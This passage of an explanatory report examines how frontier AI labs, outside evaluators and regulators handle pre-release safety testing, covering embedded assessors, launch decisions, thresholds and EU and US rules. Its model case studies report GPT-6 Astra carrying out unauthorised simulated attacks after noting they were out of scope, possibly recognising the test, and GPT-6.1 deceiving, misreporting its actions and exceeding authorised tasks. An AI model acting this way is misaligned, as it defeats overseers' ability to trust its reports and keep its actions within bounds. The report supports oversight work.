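| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and fix faults | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, separately, how well its monitors work | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
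| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Goodfire's role is closest to a contractor's, which is how Zvi describes it. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an independent check in the same sense as the other three.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They can query intermediate checkpoints and see the code, data, reasoning and rewards from relevant training runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo plans two reports. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls its right to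 publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it makes Apollo wait for the company's answer. A reply deadline would prevent the last important question of the assessment from going unanswered until after the report is published.

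Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. If its staff started on Monday 7 December, they would have 28 business days, excluding Christmas Day and New Year's Day. Fewer of those days may be useful, because many of the people they need to question will probably be on holiday. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee, and can see the report before release and request redactions. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

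#### How this compares with Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees at all. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This could discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward.

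OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools. Both points are fair descriptions of a first attempt, but Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that the assessments can't be truly independent while the company has the final say over so much of them.

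Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers from Nightingale warned that this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

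In November, OpenAI wrote that the first stage would include "selected public and unreleased models" as well as training checkpoints. If Meinke is right, Apollo is getting less than that. Evidence from one part of one model's training also couldn't show whether models had misbehaved during internal use, which is one of the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. The word "selected" leaves room for this kind of dispute. If the agreement had named the models, training stages and logs, the two sides could have found out that they disagreed before the four months began.

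### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised doubts about whether its staff could talk freely to evaluators. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a letter on 8 October, a week after losing their jobs. Korbak, who had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

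Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, and that former colleagues would be more reluctant to speak up.

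OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to embedded assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal passage in which sources said the researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

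OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company signed a new agreement with METR five weeks later, so it didn't cut METR off. But the dispute could slow future tests even if the dismissals were justified. An employee who isn't sure what they may tell an evaluator will ask a manager or a lawyer first, and a question that used to take ten minutes may take two days. The terms should state in writing what the contact person may share, who can approve anything else and how quickly. They should also protect employees who follow those rules in good faith.

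### What standing access changes

An evaluator that is already inside the company can do most of its work on earlier checkpoints, leaving mainly the comparison with the launch candidate for the days before launch. In the invented release, four business days with the final version would allow two for that comparison and two to investigate anything strange.

Temporary pilots provide less of this benefit. Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI will help with models that OpenAI develops or releases during the pilot or soon after, but not with one that begins training next summer. The two organizations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

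Evaluators can also assess companies at regular intervals instead of before each release, so no launch has to wait for an assessment. But a model finished just after one assessment may be in use for months before the next. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically. It examined the most capable internal models of several developers, along with private information about how those companies used and monitored AI. Participants decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

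Late changes still need testing under any of these arrangements. If engineers adjust a classifier the day before launch, an embedded evaluator has no more time than anyone else to test it.

The company also keeps the power to launch. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers over the bank. METR can warn Anthropic and publish its concerns, but it has no right to delay a release.

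A contract can make an evaluator's warning harder to ignore. It can require that the people deciding whether to launch receive the evaluator's findings before they decide, and that they respond in writing. It can also let the evaluator state on launch day whether it had finished testing and whether it objected. The company could still release the model, but it couldn't let the public assume that the evaluator was satisfied.

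## Deciding whether to release, restrict or delay

The developer decides whether to release, restrict or delay a model, whatever an outside evaluator finds. That decision is much harder when the launch is days away and some test results are late, incomplete or bad.

### The options

| Option | Evidence that supports it | Main costs | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch as planned | Every agreed test has finished on the launch candidate, and the scores are well clear of the thresholds | Any danger the tests missed reaches all users at once | Partly. It can withdraw the model but can't undo harm |
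| Launch with extra safeguards | The tests found a specific danger, and further tests show that the safeguards block it | Computing power, and refusals of harmless requests | Mostly. It can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model |
| Launch to a limited group | The danger comes mainly from misuse, and the developer can check who its users are | Lost sales, and no access for many honest users | Mostly. It can cut users off or admit more |
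| Delay | Important results are missing, or a fix needs testing | Lost sales, and perhaps a lost lead | Yes. It can launch when the results arrive |
| Cancel | The fault comes from the model's training, and nobody has a reliable fix | Much of the work on that version | Yes, if it keeps the weights |

The last column applies only if the developer runs the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw the model, choose its users or keep classifiers in place, because anyone with a copy can run it without them. Only delay and cancellation can then be reversed. Releasing the weights also calls for tougher tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should add if the company plans to release a model's weights, since attackers could fine-tune the model too. An unsure developer could offer the model as a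 hosted service for a few months and publish the weights later.

How long a developer should wait for late test results also depends on whether it can withdraw the model after release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the remaining tests need five days, each day of delay costs $10 million, and there is a 2% chance that the tests will reveal a flaw that would otherwise cause serious harm. If the developer couldn't withdraw the model, the $50 million wait would be worthwhile for any harm above $2.5 billion, since 2% of that is $50 million. If it could withdraw the model in time to prevent half the harm, the threshold would rise to $5 billion. A company that expects other people to bear most of the harm has less reason to wait than this calculation suggests.

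Limiting a launch to trusted users helps prevent misuse. OpenAI's framework calls this trust-based access and suggests checking identities, widening the user group gradually and stopping banned users from returning. Restricting access helps much less with a model that exceeds its instructions, because the model can do that while working for an honest customer.

A model can still pose risks if its release is cancelled, since staff may keep using it. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a news report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, says employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that some unreleased models might never reach the public. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic replied that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate its risks. The public would also lose the benefits of such models.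 Exame reports, for example, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from a research version of Claude.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether to launch a model and how much remaining risk to accept. Under the April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group first reviews a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model has crossed a threshold, another on its safeguards. The group can recommend launching, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. It should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

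The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster", so leadership can decide on a launch even if the group withholds its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who objects too often could therefore lose the position, though the framework gives no sign that this has happened. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

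OpenAI's board is the only body in this arrangement that can overrule the chief executive. It can reverse a decision or order a different course, but only if it learns of the problem in time. If the group's advice reaches the board's safety committee on Friday evening and the launch is on Monday, the board may have too little time to act.

It is also unclear how much staff support the advisers now have. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

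Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy made the final decision on Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz described this more bluntly in *Claude Opus 4.6*, writing that the chief executive "decides whatever he wants". The staff who reviewed the capability report could object but not veto the decision. METR's embedded team has no veto either.

Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise conclude that at most developers an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. When OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it notified the US government voluntarily, a White House official told Axios. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to disclose whether anyone with the power to stop a model has ever used or tested it, because an untested power may not work. OpenAI could do this for its board by publishing how many launch decisions the board has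 reversed, even if the number is zero.

### Fixed rules and judgement on the day

A developer can decide in advance what each test result will mean, or wait and judge all the evidence together. OpenAI's framework combines these approaches. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may be dangerous, but the final finding depends on a judgement of all the evidence.

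A fixed threshold is useful because staff choose it before they know which score will be inconvenient. It stops working when the test becomes too easy for models, as when Anthropic fell back on a staff survey for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz argued that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either assume the model has that ability or admit that it needed better tests. He thought Opus 4.6 was probably safe to release, but worried that the same procedure might not reveal that a later model was too dangerous.

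Thresholds are also hard to apply when a score falls just short. Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the launch candidate solves 18 out of 40, or 45%. Based on the score alone, the developer could release the model without those safeguards, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 60%, and more elicitation might raise the score.

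A safety margin deals with both problems if the developer sets it beforehand. The developer could take the top of the confidence interval and add 12 points for imperfect elicitation, about the average gain McFadyen and colleagues got on two of their benchmarks by allowing more tokens. The candidate's adjusted score would then be 72%, well over the threshold. The table shows the maximum number of tasks a model could solve and still pass.

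| Runs | Most solved without the margin | Most solved with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19 (48%) | 9 (23%) |
| 320 | 159 (just under 50%) | 105 (33%) |

The margin gives a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards a reason to allow more testing, because a model that solves 30% of the tasks fails after 40 runs but passes after 320. Giving evaluators several weeks for elicitation could also shrink the 12 points. Without a margin, a hurried test that underestimates the model makes it easier to launch.

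"No result means no launch" is a simpler rule, but staff can get around it without openly breaking it by accepting a two-page preliminary note as the result or removing the late test from the required list. A slow evaluator could also hold up a launch, which would give the company a fair argument for dropping the rule when it is most inconvenient. The rule also covers only the tests on the list. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so its sycophantic GPT-4o update would have met the rule.

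Decision-makers can use judgement to catch problems like that one, but only if they give enough weight to a tester's unease. They are less likely to do so under a deadline, because they know what each day of delay will cost, while the possible harm is vague.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a good stopping rule to the way stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. They also want a record of every important decision that names who made it and any objection that person overrode. The objection has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch.

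For the invented release used throughout, a rule that combines these ideas could read:

> If the evaluator has not delivered its results on the final version by 12 June, the launch moves back one business day for each day the results are late. If the evaluator caused the delay, we may launch to a limited group after ten days. The chief executive can override this rule only in writing and before the launch, and we will give the reason in the system card.

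The chief executive can still launch without the results under this rule, but not quietly.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The April 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements when a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
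- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, refusing it protects fewer people. OpenAI says it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

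If a rival has already released a similar model, OpenAI's policy allows weaker safeguards but still requires some. Fortune (2025) slightly overstated this when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model that posed a "critical risk" in that situation, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium".

The condition about overall risk has a weakness because each company would measure the risk it adds against a total that earlier releases had already raised. Suppose a rival's release creates 10 units of risk, and five other companies with the same clause then release in turn. If each adds 10% to the total and considers that too small to matter, the total rises by 61%, to about 16 units, even though every company has kept to the condition.

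OpenAI would also find it hard to apply the clause both quickly and honestly. To confirm that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, OpenAI would have to test that model and its safeguards, which could take as long as testing its own. It often can't see what its rivals do in private. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that OpenAI said in November it had stopped training its best models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

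The Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are adequate for any launch. This less noticeable provision may matter more than the three conditions. It doesn't require a public announcement or safeguards better than the rival's, so a competitor's release could influence an ordinary launch decision without triggering those conditions.

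*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra approached the Critical threshold. It is safer to check the clause's current wording than to rely on a summary of changes, because Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the April 2025 edition's list of changes was incomplete.

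### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops, its rivals will keep developing more advanced models without it. Amodei argued similarly in his November essay, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

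A promise that depends on having a lead lapses when the race is close, which is when testers are under the most pressure. Epoch AI's data show that close races are common. The company would also be judging its own lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether a given power to stop a model would hold if competitors continued, and under version 3.0 it often would not.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports and on a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one goal for the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, but it finished on 6 October. That is an achievement, and the public date made it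 possible to check. But Anthropic can modify its goals, so a date on the roadmap protects testers much less than a condition the company must meet before launching.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's wider strategy, arguing that it draws other companies into a race for capability while encouraging them to match safety practices he considers "woefully inadequate". Whether he is right about the practices depends on how dangerous the next models are, and Anthropic's tests are getting worse at measuring that.

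### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview. This made sense because AISI's hacking tests were becoming too easy for the model. Restricting access lets a company earn some revenue and learn from real use while evaluators write harder tests.

The Mythos case is weaker evidence that testing can move a launch date. A company may also restrict a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, and a restricted release is still a launch for the customers who get access. To show that testing caused a delay, Anthropic would need to state when it had planned a general release and which test result changed the plan.

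OpenAI restricted certain features of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It said it would expand testing and security before any release and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

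On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse.

OpenAI did well to act on a preliminary result. If it had waited until 1 September to treat Astra as Critical, its staff would have had two days to strengthen the safeguards. Because it assumed in August that Astra was Critical, they had 18 full business days between the announcement and the launch.

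It is unknown whether the tests delayed the launch by several weeks or by almost nothing. In August, Axios described the release date as unclear, and on 1 September OpenAI still declined to give one.

The case also exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules. The April 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified the safeguards and security such a model needs. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework in August, so it had to work out the requirements while a Critical model was waiting for release.

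A worrying result in an outside test did not prevent Astra's launch. Before the release, the AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated hacking exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it attacked simulated targets after being told that anything unlisted was off limits. In some runs, it took an action after stating in its reasoning that the action was out of scope.

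The institute noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, and no real system was harmed. The released model also had protections that the tested version lacked. The result is compatible with a launch under extra safeguards only if someone tested whether those safeguards stop this behaviour when an ordinary customer gives the model a routine task. Limiting the cyber features to trusted testers would not be enough.

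### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of tests stopping a planned launch. OpenAI had intended to release the model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't because the model had failed to meet the company's standards for safety and alignment.

Internal tests found that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. The model was also better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying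 within limits.

Pausing the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was more impressive than stopping a model that was worse in every way, because OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have found more useful. OpenAI also acted on a tendency to misbehave, which is harder to measure and easier to explain away than a dangerous skill. The decision did not follow from the incident of 20 September, in which a model in training got onto the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI said this was a different model.

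Still, the delay was short, and OpenAI could probably afford it. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the gap was between 17 and 47 days. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Delaying the first model of a new generation would cost a company much more if a rival's were already on sale.

OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under pressure to be accountable (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The timing doesn't make the test results less real, but it means OpenAI gained good publicity from the decision as well as a safer product.

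Outside scientists mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1, but they did not want to rely on the company's word alone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of such choices and noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

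Without a published standard, it is hard to tell how strict OpenAI was. It released GPT-6 Astra despite the AI Security Institute's findings and withheld GPT-6.1 partly because it was more deceptive than GPT-6. The two sets of tests may differ too much to compare. But if OpenAI mainly requires a new model to be no worse than the last, a fault in one released model becomes acceptable in every later version.

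Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may leave the cause in place, so the main thing to check about GPT-6.2 is whether the cause remains. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports better slides and spreadsheets and a higher score than Anthropic's Fable on a work benchmark, but gives no figures for deception or unauthorised actions. A convincing check would be to run the old tests and some new ones on GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

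### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January. This delays pre-training by six weeks, though several headlines described it as a six-week delay to a model or its release. The length of the delay doesn't indicate how long anyone will have to test the finished model, which doesn't exist yet.

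Amodei said the delay to pre-training was a precaution, not a response to a safety problem. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect the weights. This shows that a leading developer will accept what Amodei called "costly delays" even though its policy no longer commits it to pause when rivals are close. Since no test result prompted the delay, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if an evaluator reported bad results two days before a launch.

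*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, less than two weeks after the company was listed on the stock market. This suggests that investors did not mind the pause, but one rise in a share price is weak evidence, because traders may have been reacting to something else. It still counts against the claim that a company's share price automatically falls when it acts cautiously.

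Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay of its latest frontier model "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. If Anthropic stated before January what progress it requires, outsiders could judge whether it had kept to its own standard.

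## Rules and joint commitments that protect testing time

A company that delays a launch to finish testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. A law or joint commitment could prevent this by holding both companies to the same minimum. It would need to state how many days testers get, who the testers are, which version of the model they test, and what happens to a developer that allows less time. The table compares the main rules and commitments in Europe and the United States, and an international pledge from 2024, on these points.

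| Instrument | Minimum testing time | Who gets it | Version | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | 20 business days, given as an example | The developer's own evaluators and outside ones | Not fixed for a new model | The Commission can investigate and impose fines under the AI Act |
| US executive order (June 2026) | None. Access lasts "up to 30 days" | Federal agencies | Not fixed | Nothing |
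| White House Accord (September 2026) | None | An outside auditor, for an unspecified time | Not fixed | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | None | Nobody | None | Fines only for breaking its other duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Nobody | None | Fines only for breaking its other duties |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None | Nobody | None | Nothing |

Only the European code gives a number of days that a tester could ask for.

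### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and limit "systemic risks", meaning harms that could spread across a whole society. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet that duty. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

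Appendix 3.4 of the chapter says evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Because the time is supposed to depend on how novel the method is, a developer could defend a shorter period for a familiar automated test, and an evaluator with a new method could ask for more.

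The code doesn't reserve any of the 20 days for the launch candidate. A developer could use all of them on a checkpoint from April and launch a much-changed model in June. Its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would still have to explain how scores differed between the versions. The rules for updates are stricter. If a developer deliberately changes a released model, for example by training it further or giving it new tools, and the change undermines the earlier case that the risks were acceptable, the developer has to finish a new assessment before the changed version goes on sale. During training, developers can use lighter tests that don't have to meet the 20-day standard.

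Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Its benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect more risk. A new frontier model should not qualify, since it normally scores higher than the old one.

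The other exception applies when a developer looks early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. In the hypothetical release from the first section, results are due on 12 June. Testing for 20 business days would start on 18 May, so the call would have to open by 20 April. A developer that starts later may have to rely on the exception. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks, but that may be easier than finding an evaluator and waiting for the results.

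The AI Office might not learn how long testers had until after the launch. If it believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver its full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the developer needs to supply only its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks. For the hypothetical launch on 17 June, the full report could arrive as late as 8 July.

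Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

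These powers give the 20-day period some force but don't make it a legal minimum. The Future of Life Institute notes that developers can show they comply with the Act in other ways. If a developer allowed only ten days, the Commission would probably have to argue that the developer's risk assessment as a whole was inadequate. European law also controls only the European launch, so a developer could release a model in the United States first and finish the European assessment while American customers were using it.

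### Thirty days for the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

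Access lasts for "up to 30 days" before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so the figure is close to the European one, but it is a maximum, and a developer that gives the agencies two days still complies with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be earlier than the public release that some news reports give as the end point. Agencies could therefore have more time before the public launch if the developer lets them keep testing.

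The length seems to be a political compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials pushed for 14. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also describes the cut from 90 days. Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar one because he worried it could weaken America's technological edge, according to Newsday (2026). The signed order says this part of it cannot be used to require a licence or approval for new models.

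*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. The framework covers only hacking, so a developer could complete it without anyone in government checking whether its model deceives people or helps with biological weapons. The administration had still not published it in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, though Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive".

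Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense because a published test could leak into training data, but there is less reason to keep the rules on access secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. The government could publish which version of each model it had, and for how many days, without revealing any test tasks.

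The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the further problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as outside assessors, though it accepts that this would take more time and resources. If the assessors had to work within the same 30 days, everyone would have less time to test.

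#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law.

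The accord has no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor checks whether a company's controls work, but could do so once a year, regardless of when the company launches models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

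The accord has nevertheless had some effect. OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the later date.

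Those January standards are an early chance for the signatories to agree on a minimum testing period. They could commit to giving an outside evaluator a set number of days with every major model and publishing the dates. The government's own advice doesn't set a minimum. In October, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. They include assessing risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and starting only when leadership is satisfied, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Such an assessment could take anywhere from an afternoon to a month.

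### State laws and the Seoul commitments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played. The law does not set a testing period, so a developer could comply by reporting that an outside evaluator had the model for one day.

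SB 53 can still protect testing time indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty. If a company commits to 20 business days of testing in its framework, California's attorney general can hold it to that promise. But this gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a launch decision, where the company loses $10 million for each day of delay, that is less than the loss from two and a half hours of delay.

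New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California in requiring published frameworks and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't set a testing period either. A general duty to test or audit a model doesn't guarantee a number of days or a named version, so those are the details to check in other state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315.

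At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments helped make safety frameworks normal, but they let each company decide how long an assessment should take.

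### Which government tests first

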